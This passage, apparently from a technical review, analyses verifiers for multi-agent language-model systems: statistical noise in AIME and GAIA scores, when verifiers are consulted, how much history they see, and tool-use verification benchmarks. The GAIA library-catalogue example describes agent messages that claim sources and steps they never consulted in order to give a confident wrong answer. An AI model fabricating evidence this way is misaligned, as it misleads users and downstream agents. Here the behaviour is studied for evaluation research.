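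The effect of prompt wording is harder to average out than run-to-run noise. When Khalifa and colleagues used reasoning models as judges on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, changing a few words of the instructions moved the F1 score by up to 3 or 4 points in some cases. The judges also had trouble reaching a verdict, which was reflected in the length of their critiques. For one 14-billion-parameter judge, accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens long, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000. Fine-tuning mostly fixed this problem, except in QwQ-32B-Preview, which failed to give a verdict slightly more often afterwards.

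When a verdict is missing in MAS-ProVe, the program keeps the first candidate, which amounts to a random choice. The study tested its general-purpose judges with only one prompt wording, so it's unclear how much their scores depend on the prompt.

### Too few runs and too few questions

One answer changes the score on a single AIME run by 3.33 points with 30 questions, or 4.17 with 24, so the score can move by several points without meaning much. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports best-of-N scores on AIME 2024. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier, the score was 30.0 percent for 32 candidates, 26.7 for 64 and 33.3 for 128, or 9, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 30. These differences are too small to show whether more candidates help.

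Scores vary for two reasons. A system that runs again on the same questions gets some different ones right, and a different set of questions would be easier or harder for it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. Their variances add up. If pᵢ is the chance that the system answers question i correctly, p̄ is the average chance and n is the number of questions, the variance of one run's score is

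p̄(1 − p̄) / n = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n + (variance of pᵢ) / n

The first term on the right is the noise from rerunning, and the second is the noise from having few questions.

Suppose a team always solves 10 of 30 questions, never solves another 10 and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Its average score is 50 percent. The standard deviation is 5.3 points from rerunning the test and 7.5 from the choice of questions, for a total of 9.1. Averaging three runs lowers the rerun noise to 3.0 points, but no number of reruns reduces the noise from the choice of questions. Only rerun noise matters for deciding which verifier is better on these 30 questions, while both kinds matter for predicting which will be better on next year's AIME.

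#### What repeated runs look like

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine small models, each run 20 times on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on a 30-question test can't be more than 9.1 points if the model answers each question independently. In the paper's final table, based on ten runs per model, the highest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7.

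*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME 2024. It retested three OpenRS models, whose reported gains had been 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the three models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent, compared with 28.7 for the model they were built from. None of the differences was statistically significant.

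Some variation doesn't show up in reruns on one machine. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even when averaged over several runs. Switching evaluation programs changed one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7 percent and left another's unchanged.

In a larger set of runs, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model that critiques its own steps answer every AIME 2024 question 128 times. Their paper, *Stepwise Think-Critique*, splits the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. Accuracy averaged 27.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between groups. Since each group averages eight runs, a single run would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, in line with the other studies.

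The share of questions with at least one right answer among the eight, which is what a perfect selector would score, averaged 56.5 percent with a standard deviation of 5.5. The most that a verifier could achieve is therefore much harder to pin down than the average accuracy. In the study's main results, that share was 63.3 percent when the model wrote no critiques and 56.7 percent when it did. That is a difference of two questions and well within the noise. (The researchers trained only one copy of the model, so these figures leave out any variation from training.)

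Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran reasoning methods and models 30 times per configuration on six tasks. In one comparison of two leading methods, on questions that require facts from several documents, the better one won only 77 percent of head-to-head runs, so a single run of each would fail to show its lead about a quarter of the time. Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random word choice, didn't make the scores steadier. The variation might come from how providers batch requests or from randomness within the methods themselves.

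### Four more right answers

DyLAN on AIME 2024 is a typical MAS-ProVe result. It scored 81.11 percent (standard deviation 5.09) without a verifier and 85.56 percent (standard deviation 1.93) when the judge chose after every agent's call. Over three runs of 30 questions, these scores correspond to 73 and 77 correct answers out of 90.

Only one set of whole-number results fits each of these pairs of figures, so the unverified runs must have had 23, 24 and 26 correct answers, and the judged runs 25, 26 and 26. DyLAN's best run without a verifier was therefore as good as its best run with the judge. Across the nine possible pairings of a judged run with an unverified one, the judged run has more correct answers in six, the same number in two and fewer in one.

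The standard error of the 4.4-point difference, counting only rerun noise, is

√(5.09² / 3 + 1.93² / 3) = 3.1 points

The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error. With so few runs, it would have to be nearly three times the standard error to be significant at the 5 percent level. The judge may well have helped DyLAN here, but three runs are too few to establish it.

#### Comparing question by question

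Both versions of DyLAN answered the same 30 questions, so their results can be analyzed with a paired comparison, which is based on the gain on each question and how much those gains vary. A question that is easy for both versions, or too hard for both, has a gain of zero and adds little noise.

The team in the earlier example faced 10 easy questions, 10 hopeless ones and 10 with an even chance. If a verifier raises the chance on the last ten from 50 to 65 percent, the average score rises by 5 points. If the team were tested with and without the verifier on different sets of 30 questions, the choice of questions alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. Using the same questions for both reduces this to 1.3 points. Rerun noise would still have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points with three runs of each version, so a real 5-point gain would be hard to detect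 even on the same questions.

For DyLAN, a paired comparison could make the evidence stronger or weaker. If the judge added one right answer on each of four questions and changed nothing else, the standard error of the gain would be 2.1 points, and the gain would be just significant at the 5 percent level. If the judge instead added one right answer on each of 12 questions and lost one on each of eight others, the net gain would still be 4.4 points, but its standard error would be 5.0 points. MAS-ProVe's tables report only averages and standard deviations, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

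#### How many runs a 5-point difference needs

If both versions have the same standard deviation s between runs, the number of runs each one needs to have an 80 percent chance of revealing a true difference d at the 5 percent level is roughly

runs = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a 5-point difference and a standard deviation of 4 points, which is typical of MAS-ProVe, this calculation gives 10 runs. The true number is closer to 11 because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 5 points raises the number to about 16. Potatmitis and colleagues used a different calculation and found that nine runs are enough to tell whether a system is too noisy for a 5-point difference to be reliable. They ran 30, which narrowed the typical 95 percent confidence interval to under 2 points.

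With three runs and a standard deviation of 4 points, a difference must be at least about 12 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. In MAS-ProVe's main experiment, three of the 72 changes from the baseline on AIME were that large, and two of those were decreases.

### Whether the judge's lead is real

A result from one setting is weak evidence, but across the 36 settings in the main experiment, the judge led the reward model by an average of 2.7 points. Rerun noise gives that average a standard error of only about 0.7 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the lead. The judge also led on average within each of the six systems, by margins ranging from 0.7 points with ADAS to 5.1 with MAS-Zero.

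The individual settings also favor the judge. It leads in all nine settings where the gap is larger than rerun noise would usually produce, as judged by a t-test at the 5 percent level on the reported averages and standard deviations. If the two verifiers were equally good, we would expect about two such gaps. The judge's overall tally of 24 wins to 12 is less convincing by itself, since 36 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time.

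The judge also raised scores by an average of 4.1 points over using no verifier, with a standard error of about 0.8, so noise is unlikely to explain the gain.

More runs wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, though. All six systems took their questions from the same 60 AIME problems and 103 GAIA tasks. If a few of these happened to suit the judge, they would have raised its score in many of the 36 settings, which could make the results look like stronger evidence than they are.

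### Whether verification makes answers steadier

Venkataramani and colleagues argue that verification mainly makes a team more reliable on questions it can already solve, and rarely helps it solve questions it otherwise couldn't. To investigate this, they sorted the AIME questions by difficulty, based on GPT-5-mini's 30 solo attempts at each.

| | Easy (21 to 30 right) | Medium (11 to 20) | Hard (0 to 10) |
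|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| AIME 2025 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

They then counted how many of a team's three runs got each question right. A question that no run got right is a stable failure, one that all three got right is a stable success, and one that only one or two got right is unstable. They compared each team without a verifier, with the GPT-5-mini judge choosing after every agent's call, and in its "best configuration", the version that had scored highest.

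Accuracy gains were small at every level of difficulty. Relative gains were largest on the hard questions, partly because accuracy there started low, and going from 5 to 10 percent counts as doubling. The clearest change was that the best configuration's successes were noticeably more stable. Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that verification works mainly by reducing variance.

However, any gain in accuracy would produce more stable successes. A team with a 60 percent chance of solving a question in one run has a 22 percent chance of solving it in all three. Raising the single-run chance to 70 percent raises the chance of solving it in all three to 34 percent.

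#### The spread between runs

In the main experiment, verification did not reduce how much a team's score varied from run to run, based on the reported standard deviations averaged over all six systems. Scores should have varied less if verification made answers steadier.

| Verifier | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| LLM judge | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
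| Reward model | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Process reward model | 5.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Scores varied slightly more with each type of verifier than without one. The judge's high variation on AIME 2024 comes largely from ADAS, whose best and worst runs differed by seven of 24 questions when the judge chose after full rounds. The claim about steadiness concerns the judge's choices after every agent's call, so the fairest comparison uses only those settings on AIME. Their average standard deviation was 4.5 points, the same as without a verifier.

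A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, and the true value could easily be half as large or several times larger. The small increases in the table therefore don't show that verifiers make teams less steady. But if steadiness were the main benefit, the average standard deviations should have fallen at least a little.

In *ReasonBENCH*, whole-run effects explained only about 1 percent of the variation in results, so most of the noise arises separately on each question. At least for systems like the ones it covers, it is therefore unlikely that answers to most questions became steadier but whole runs going up and down together hid the improvement.

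Potatmitis and colleagues also tested directly whether a verifier can make a system steadier. They ran three search methods on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. These methods normally rely on an imperfect evaluator to score partial solutions. When they replaced it with a perfect one, average scores rose and the runs became more alike. An imperfect evaluator adds its own noise to the search. A good enough verifier could therefore have the effect that Venkataramani and colleagues describe, but the ones in MAS-ProVe seem to have been too unreliable.

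#### Questions that failed three times

The second half of the claim concerns questions that a team got wrong in all three unverified runs. Even with the best configuration, the team rarely got one of these right in all three runs, and most were right in only one or two runs or in none. Venkataramani and colleagues call these questions "fundamentally unsolvable" for the team and conclude that a verifier can't overcome this limit.

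Three failures are weak evidence that a question is unsolvable. A team with a 30 percent chance of solving a question fails three times in a row 34 percent of the time. In its next three runs, with no verifier, it has a 66 percent chance of at least one success but only a 3 percent chance of three. A mixture of such questions and ones the team can't solve would produce the reported pattern without a verifier. A second set of three unverified runs would have shown how many of the failed questions the team solves by chance, but the study doesn't include one.

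Another result from the study suggests that the limit isn't absolute. The study also calculated the share of questions that each unverified team solved in at least one of its three runs. The best configurations of AFlow on AIME 2024 and DyLAN on AIME 2025 had average accuracies above that share, so they must have solved some questions that the unverified teams failed all three times. A verifier can lead a multi-agent system to answers that the unverified team wouldn't have given, because it can change what later agents read and therefore what they write. Luck could again account for some of the recovered questions.

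### Picking a winner after seeing the scores

Much of the evidence for steadier answers and recovered questions comes from the best configuration, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores. This inflates its stability and recovery results as well as its accuracy, because a configuration that got a few extra questions right by chance will also have more stable successes and more recoveries.

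The study's tables give the judge configurations' scores on both exams, so a fairer test is to pick the best configuration on one year's questions and look up its score on the other year's. The table below averages the results over the six systems, splitting ties evenly.

| How to pick the judge configuration | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 66.3 | 55.9 |
| At random | 73.7 | 61.1 |
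| Best on the other year's questions | 73.9 | 61.7 |
| Best on the same questions | 76.5 | 66.6 |

Choosing the best configuration after seeing the scores appears to gain 2.8 points over a random choice on AIME 2024 and 5.5 points on AIME 2025. When the configuration chosen on one year's exam is tested on the other's, the gain shrinks to 0.2 and 0.6 points. Adding a judge still raises the average score in both years, but a good score on one exam hardly helps to identify the best configuration for the other.

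## When the verifier is consulted and how much it is shown

Adding a verifier to a multi-agent system means deciding when it chooses among candidates and how much of the earlier work it receives with them. Venkataramani and colleagues varied the timing for all three verifier types, but varied the amount of earlier work only for the GPT-5-mini judge choosing after each call.

### One AFlow run checked two ways

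In one AFlow workflow for AIME, the first model call produces a brief answer and the second produces a step-by-step solution. A third call chooses one of them, and ordinary code extracts the last whole number from the chosen text. A fourth call then writes and runs a program to check that number. If the check returns no number, a fifth call computes the answer from scratch.

Suppose this workflow gets the bases problem, where the right answer is 70 and a solver who wrongly admits base 7 gets 77. With verification after each call, the model writes three brief answers and the verifier keeps one, then three step-by-step solutions, and so on. A judge that finds base 7 in one of the long solutions can reject that solution before the third call receives it. But the brief answers are little more than numbers, so they contain hardly any reasoning to check. The verifier never checks the line of code,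 because the code isn't a call to a model. If the chosen solution ends "the sum is 70, from 2 bases", the code extracts 2, and the fourth call has to catch the mistake.

When verification comes after a full round, the workflow runs three times from start to finish and the verifier compares the three records. Each record shows both solutions, which one was chosen, the result of the program's check and the final answer. The verifier can easily spot a mismatch, such as a final answer of 2 when the solution arrives at 70. However, it must choose one whole record, so it can't combine a good solution from one run with a good program from another.

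Either way, the agents' model makes 12 calls, three for each of the four. When each call is checked, the verifier makes four choices instead of one, and the next call can't start until the verifier has chosen. In their conference slides, Venkataramani and colleagues describe full-round verification as coarser but requiring less computation. In this workflow it saves three verifier calls per question, which matters more for a judge that writes explanations than for a small reward model.

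A verifier can help more by choosing after each call than by choosing among complete runs. Suppose a team makes four calls that must all be right, and each is independently right 80 percent of the time. A single run then succeeds 41 percent of the time. A perfect verifier raises this to 79 percent by choosing among three complete runs, or to 97 percent by choosing among three attempts at each call. If the verifier chooses perfectly only half the time and otherwise picks at random, these figures fall to 60 and 64 percent. Complete runs may also be easier to judge, since the verifier can compare their final answers. If that raised its rate of perfect choices from 50 to 70 percent, choosing among complete runs would succeed 68 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for choosing after each call.

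### Which teams favoured which timing

Neither timing was better overall. Across 54 comparisons (six systems, three benchmarks and three verifiers), choosing after each call scored higher in 29, choosing after full rounds scored higher in 24, and one was a tie after rounding. The table below shows the change in percentage points from switching from each call to full rounds, averaged over the three benchmarks.

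| System | LLM judge | Reward model | Process reward model | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | −5.2 | +2.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| AFlow | −2.7 | −8.0 | −6.9 | −5.9 |
| ADAS | +0.8 | −3.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| MaAS | +2.7 | +5.3 | +0.8 | +2.9 |
| DyLAN | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| MAS-Zero | −3.9 | −0.5 | +2.7 | −0.6 |

The timing of verification made the clearest difference for AFlow, which did better with verification after each call whichever verifier it used. The average difference of 5.9 points is more than three times its standard error from run-to-run noise. MaAS did better with verification after full rounds for all three verifiers, but the average difference of 2.9 points is just under twice its standard error. DyLAN's average differences are small, but its results varied by benchmark. On GAIA, it did better with verification after each call, by 2.6 to 6.8 points depending on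 the verifier. On AIME, it did better with verification after full rounds by an average of 1.3 points, which is well within the noise.

The other three systems have no preference that holds across verifier types. Venkataramani and colleagues write that Debate and MAS-Zero benefit more consistently from full-round verification, especially with the judge, but on both AIME exams their scores for Debate were better after full rounds only with the reward model. With the judge, Debate scored 8.4 points lower after full rounds on AIME 2024 and 9.6 points lower on AIME 2025. MAS-Zero with the judge gained 2.2 points from full rounds on AIME 2024 and 0.6 on GAIA, but lost 14.4 on AIME 2025. The researchers also list ADAS as favouring verification after each call, which is true with the reward model on every benchmark but with the judge only on AIME 2024.

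A developer who changes the verifier may therefore have to test the timing again.

### Spacing the checks for a single solver

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies the timing more finely, using single models and process reward models. Its search checks the work every g steps and becomes best-of-N selection when g equals the length of the solution. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did best with g = 3, where its peak score on 500 MATH problems was about 4 points higher than with g = 1. A weaker general-purpose model did best with g = 1.

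On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, less frequent checks tended to work better for all the pairs of models once there was enough compute. Within MATH, though, harder problems needed more frequent checks, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how often to check. Many checks were redundant. With one process reward model, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1 percent of the score range.

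Sparser checks save more in this search than in MAS-ProVe. Only the surviving solutions continue after each check, and they branch again just before the next check. If checks are g steps apart and each survivor has B branches, the solver writes (g − 1 + B) / g steps for every step of progress. With four branches, that is 4 steps when g = 1 and 2 when g = 3. In MAS-ProVe, all three candidates run to the end of the round, so sparser checks don't reduce the work done by the agents' model.

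The best timing might also depend on the type of verifier. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested ten judges with a range of single solvers and measured how much of the available gain over the solver's default answer each verifier captured. When the verifiers chose among ten finished answers, the best judge captured 18 percent and the best reward model 11 percent. When they guided mathematics and coding solutions line by line, the best judge captured 14 percent, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model used in MAS-ProVe, captured about 20 percent.

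In teams, the process reward model did worse than the judge in 17 of 18 settings when consulted after each agent's call. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Zhou and colleagues, because an agent's message is much longer than a line and the judges they tested were older open models.

In another setup, the solver finished each partial solution before the verifier scored it, so early choices could be based on complete solutions. In mathematics, this helped the process reward model and seven of the ten judges, and slightly hurt the other three.

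### How much history the judge received

In the context experiment, the GPT-5-mini judge received the candidates for the current step in one of four forms:

- the current step alone
- the full history plus the current step
- a summary of everything, including the current step
- a summary of the history plus the current step in full

The scores below are in that order. Venkataramani and colleagues did not test the last form on GAIA or with Debate.

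| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 81.1 / 81.1 / 77.8 / – | 63.0 / 63.0 / 70.0 / – | 30.3 / 30.3 / 24.8 |
| AFlow | 79.2 / 76.4 / 76.4 / 80.6 | 65.3 / 58.3 / 69.4 / 66.7 | 18.1 / 21.7 / 16.9 |
| ADAS | 72.2 / 73.3 / 70.8 / 73.6 | 66.7 / 58.3 / 65.3 / 66.7 | 22.5 / 20.9 / 22.1 |
| MaAS | 81.9 / 80.6 / 84.7 / 84.7 | 65.3 / 61.1 / 62.5 / 68.1 | 24.1 / 26.9 / 23.5 |
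| DyLAN | 86.7 / 85.6 / 82.2 / 86.7 | 80.0 / 70.0 / 80.0 / 78.9 | 20.7 / 18.1 / 14.1 |
| MAS-Zero | 48.9 / 47.8 / 48.9 / 42.2 | 45.6 / 42.2 / 32.2 / 33.3 | 17.3 / 17.4 / 15.1 |
| Average without Debate | 73.8 / 72.7 / 72.6 / 73.6 | 64.6 / 58.0 / 61.9 / 62.7 | 20.5 / 21.0 / 18.3 |

The first two entries for debate are identical on every benchmark, including the standard deviations. Separate runs would almost never match exactly, so the same results were probably entered twice. The debate results therefore can't show whether history helps.

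In the other five systems, showing the verifier only the current step gave better results than showing it the full history in nine of ten AIME comparisons. The average advantage was 1.1 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, and the AIME 2025 advantage was 2.7 times its standard error. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, where DyLAN scored 80.00 percent with the current step alone and 70.00 percent with the full history, but this gap is only a little over twice its standard error.

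Venkataramani and colleagues suggest that a long history distracts the judge. Another possible reason is that a mathematical message often restates what it relies on, so a judge can check it without the earlier messages. For example, a judge that reads "base 7 also works" can compare 7 with 9 without knowing which agent first proposed it.

The researchers also conclude that summaries work best for MaAS and DyLAN, whose agents write the most text. This holds for MaAS, where a summary of the history plus the current step beat the current step alone by 2.8 points, or two more right answers out of 72, on each AIME exam. For DyLAN, however, neither kind of summary ever beat the current step alone. On AIME 2025, MAS-Zero scored 32.2 and 33.3 with the two kinds of summary, below the 35.6 it reached without a verifier.

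#### Summaries on GAIA

On GAIA, showing the judge a summary of everything gave the lowest score in five of the six systems. With DyLAN and Debate, this scored 5.3 and 6.3 points lower than using no verifier. Venkataramani and colleagues attribute the low scores to details lost in the summaries. In the question about the harlequin shrimp, for example, a summary might say that an agent found the sea star's length but omit the figure or the paper it came from.

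The summariser's instructions make this more likely because they require it to keep all logical steps, mathematical derivations and final answers, but do not mention sources, web addresses or quoted passages. By contrast, *AgentBrew* (2026) uses summaries to help a tool-using agent remember its earlier work, and these must include key facts and concrete identifiers such as file paths and web addresses. That system also keeps the three most recent steps in full.

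The judge on GAIA never received a summary of the history together with the full current step, so it's unclear whether the harmful omissions were details from earlier steps or from the three candidates. If they were from the candidates, the remedy would be to summarise only the history.

### What the context costs

Venkataramani and colleagues also report the average number of tokens per question for each form of context, for every system except Debate.

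| System | Average steps | Current step | Full history | Summary of everything | Summary plus current step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyLAN | 4.4 | 1,197 | 2,281 | 467 | 1,650 |
| MaAS | 4.8 | 3,001 | 8,826 | 651 | 3,639 |
| AFlow | 5.2 | 366 | 1,755 | 574 | 914 |
| ADAS | 11.1 | 313 | 915 | 560 | 833 |
| MAS-Zero | 21.6 | 331 | 1,410 | 590 | 861 |

For MaAS, summarising the full history cut the token count by 93 percent, from 8,826 to 651. For AFlow, ADAS and MAS-Zero, the summary was longer than the current step alone, so it saved tokens only compared with the full history. These counts can't include the tokens the summariser used, because it would have to read far more than 651 tokens to summarise MaAS's work.

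A verifier that sees the full history rereads all the earlier steps at every checkpoint. With n steps of equal length, it reads n(n + 1) / 2 steps in total instead of n, which is (n + 1) / 2 times as much. For MaAS this predicts a factor of 2.9, which matches the measured counts. For MAS-Zero it predicts 11.3, but the measured factor is 4.3, perhaps because some of its agents work in parallel and don't add to one another's history.

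A separate table in the study gives the growth in tokens relative to the current step alone, but its figures don't match these counts. For MaAS with a summary of everything, it lists a 24 percent increase, but the count falls from 3,001 to 651, a 78 percent decrease. For DyLAN with full history, it lists a 261 percent increase, but the counts give 91 percent. Averaging the growth over individual questions could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not an increase where the average count falls by 78 percent. The study's claim that summaries add about 25 percent more tokens in every system is therefore unreliable.

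All these inputs are short compared with real tool-use records, which often exceed 100,000 tokens according to *AgentBrew*. At that length, the verifier can only be shown part of the record. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a scorer that accepts at most 8,192 tokens. It drops the oldest steps until the rest fits, but always keeps the task and the step it is scoring. This takes little compute, but it can remove the message where an error began.

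### Whole records and single steps

How much history helps a verifier may depend on what it has to decide. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o look for the cause of failures in multi-agent records from GAIA and a similar benchmark. On records from a hand-designed team, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 57 percent of cases when it received the whole record at once, and in 36 percent when it went through the record step by step. Going step by step was better for naming the exact step, at 7.9 percent compared with 4.4 percent for the whole record, though guessing would have achieved 4.2 percent.

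The difference in naming the step is only about two records, but it went the same way in a larger set of records from automatically designed teams. Going step by step also used 87,720 tokens, compared with 17,106 for reading the whole record at once. Combining the methods, by first finding the agent from the whole record and then checking only that agent's steps, raised the step score to 12.3 percent but used 149,177 tokens.

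mala-lab's *VerifyMAS* keeps the full record but narrows the question, by checking specific hypotheses about what went wrong before locating the agent. Another approach is to select original evidence instead of summarising it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, rate every screenshot for its relevance to each success criterion and give the verifier the most relevant ones. An exact price or date stays legible this way, though the verifier can still miss a detail if the rating step overlooks it.

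### The untested reward models

Nobody has repeated the MAS-ProVe context experiment with the reward model or the process reward model. In the main experiment, all three verifiers received the full history, which was the judge's worst input on AIME 2025 in four of the five systems with usable results. The full history may have hurt the reward models' results too. Shorter inputs could help them even more than they helped the judge, because a single message looks more like the single-solver work in their training data. Any reward model with a short input limit would also lose part of a long history. However, a process reward model trained on partial transcripts of a team's messages, such as the one in *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025), might need the history. Shorter inputs could therefore widen or narrow the judge's lead in the main experiment.

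## Verifying tool use

A verifier can check a line of algebra by reading only that line and the ones before it. But when an agent writes that a web page gives a certain price or that a command repaired a database, the evidence is on the page or in the database. The trajectory contains at best a copy of what the tool returned, and often only the agent's description of it. The search agent that Venkataramani and colleagues built for ADAS and MAS-Zero receives up to five results in its prompt, each with a title, a link and a short excerpt, but it passes on only its own reasoning and answer. A verifier that reads only this output can't tell whether the excerpts supported the answer.

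Many tool calls are also neither right nor wrong. A search that finds nothing may have been a sensible attempt, and its value may depend on what the agent does next. Other actions are irreversible, which is a problem when a loop runs three candidates and keeps one. Running three searches does no harm, but if each candidate sends an email, all three emails are sent before the verifier chooses.

### The library catalogue

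One GAIA question concerns BASE, an academic search engine run by Bielefeld University Library. As of 2020, one article in an unknown language under Dewey class 633 had a different flag from the others. The task is to name the country the article was from, which is Guatemala.

In the trajectory that Venkataramani and colleagues print, the first message reports that BASE blocks automated access and asks for a screenshot. The verifier then has three candidates for the next message. Candidate 1 reports finding no archived copy of the listing and declines to name a country. Candidates 2 and 3 both answer Switzerland. Candidate 2 attributes the answer to datasets of questions and answers about web content, and candidate 3 to "validation files" from recent shared tasks. Neither names a file, gives a link or quotes an entry.

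The two wrong answers look more complete than the honest one. Both list numbered steps, including finding the record and reading its flag, although neither candidate had opened the catalogue. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since the same model produced both from the same prompt. A careful judge could object that a set of questions and answers would be a leaked answer key, not evidence about the catalogue. It could also notice that all three candidates describe class 633 as horticulture or plant disease, when it covers field crops. But that mistake is irrelevant to the flag, and nothing in the text indicates Guatemala.

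Even the reported block is hard to check. According to Candidate 1, the site is publicly available and the problem is a lack of indexed listings. If the team had the kind of search tool described above, it could not have opened and filtered the catalogue anyway.

Venkataramani and colleagues don't report which candidate the judge chose, but they print its ruling on the AIME problem about the divisors of 2025, where it worked out the answer before ranking the candidates. It could not work out the answer here without access to the catalogue. Its prompt covers correctness, reasoning and completeness but not sources, and the completeness criterion favours a candidate that names a country.

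None of the three messages would earn credit on GAIA. The choice among them still matters in the middle of a trajectory, because candidate 1 leaves the question open for later agents, while the other two give them false information.

### Fabrications that a reader can catch

A verifier can detect some invented evidence if the trajectory includes the tool calls and their outputs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a verifier chooses the better of two complete tool-use trajectories. Their rubric for planning tasks gives the lowest score to a trajectory in which the agent claims a tool call it never made, or attributes facts to a tool that the tool's output lacks or contradicts. For some of the harder pairs, they had a model slightly edit the agent's text but leave the recorded calls and outputs unchanged, so a verifier has to check the text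 against those records.

People can verify tool use fairly reliably. Agreement between two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on refusing unsafe requests. Scalar reward models, reward models that write out their reasoning, and prompted LLM judges all had substantial difficulty and did much worse on long trajectories.

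### Right, wrong or neutral

*AgentProcessBench* (March 2026) tests how well verifiers judge individual steps. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 human-labeled steps. The tasks come in equal numbers from four benchmarks: GAIA; HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents; and BFCL and τ²-Bench, which involve longer sequences of tool calls.

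A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference. For example, a request to a valid address that returns an error gets 0, while repeating a failed action unchanged usually gets −1. Every step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

Two experts labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. They could consult official solutions and three models' labels, which may have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' labels, they matched the original labels on 84.1 percent of steps.

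All 20 verifiers were prompted language models rather than trained models with a scalar head, although the benchmark paper describes them as acting as process reward models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly, close to the agreement between the two groups of experts. But it correctly located the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8 percent of trajectories. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 68.5 and 52.0 percent on the same two measures. On the longest quarter of trajectories, models' scores for locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

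The step scores overstate the verifiers' skill because most steps are good. Based on the label counts in *AgentProcessBench*, a verifier that marked every step +1 would score roughly 63 percent, and eight of the 11 open models did worse than that. *SeekJudge* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer programs, reports F1 scores because only about 500 of its roughly 5,000 step labels are errors. GAIA is the most informative part of *AgentProcessBench* because approving every step there would score only about 38 percent, compared with 79.7 percent for Gemini and 53.1 percent for the best open model.

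The models' main error was giving +1 too often. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they most often mislabeled as good. The benchmark's creators explain that a neutral step's value may become clear only later, when the agent either uses or ignores what it found. The prompt makes these steps harder to label because it instructs the verifier to judge each step only on the information available at that point.

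#### Choosing among eight attempts

The same study tested whether step labels help choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question. One rule keeps the first attempt the verifier judges successful, another keeps the attempt with the highest share of steps labelled +1, and the combined rule uses step labels to choose among the attempts judged successful. The reported percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, so the table gives the number answered correctly.

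| Verifier | Outcome verdict | Share of +1 steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 19 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 30 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 29 | 31 |

The combined rule beat the outcome rule with all five verifiers, by one to eight questions. Some of this gain comes from the outcome rule's arbitrary choice of the first approved attempt. A majority vote without any verifier got 26 questions right, and an oracle would have got 41. With the combined rule, only three of the verifiers beat the majority vote.

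The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. When the researchers removed the rule about errors carrying forward, the number of correct answers fell from 34 to 27 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking but rose from 26 to 28 for the version without extended reasoning.

### Do mathematical process reward models carry over?

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests trained process reward models. A verifier receives the task history, tool descriptions and two possible next actions, and must pick the correct action, so guessing scores 50 percent. Some of the wrong actions come from asking a model for the next step at a point in a reference solution. Others come from complete failed attempts. A language model with access to the reference solution identified the first error in each attempt and wrote a corrected action.

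Three language models then checked the labels. The researchers kept pairs that all three approved, dropped those that all three rejected, and had people review some of the rest. In a sample of 100 checked pairs, the labels agreed with human judgement 96 percent of the time. The dataset has nearly 1,000 pairs, of which 445 form the test set.

| Verifier | Type | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
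|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
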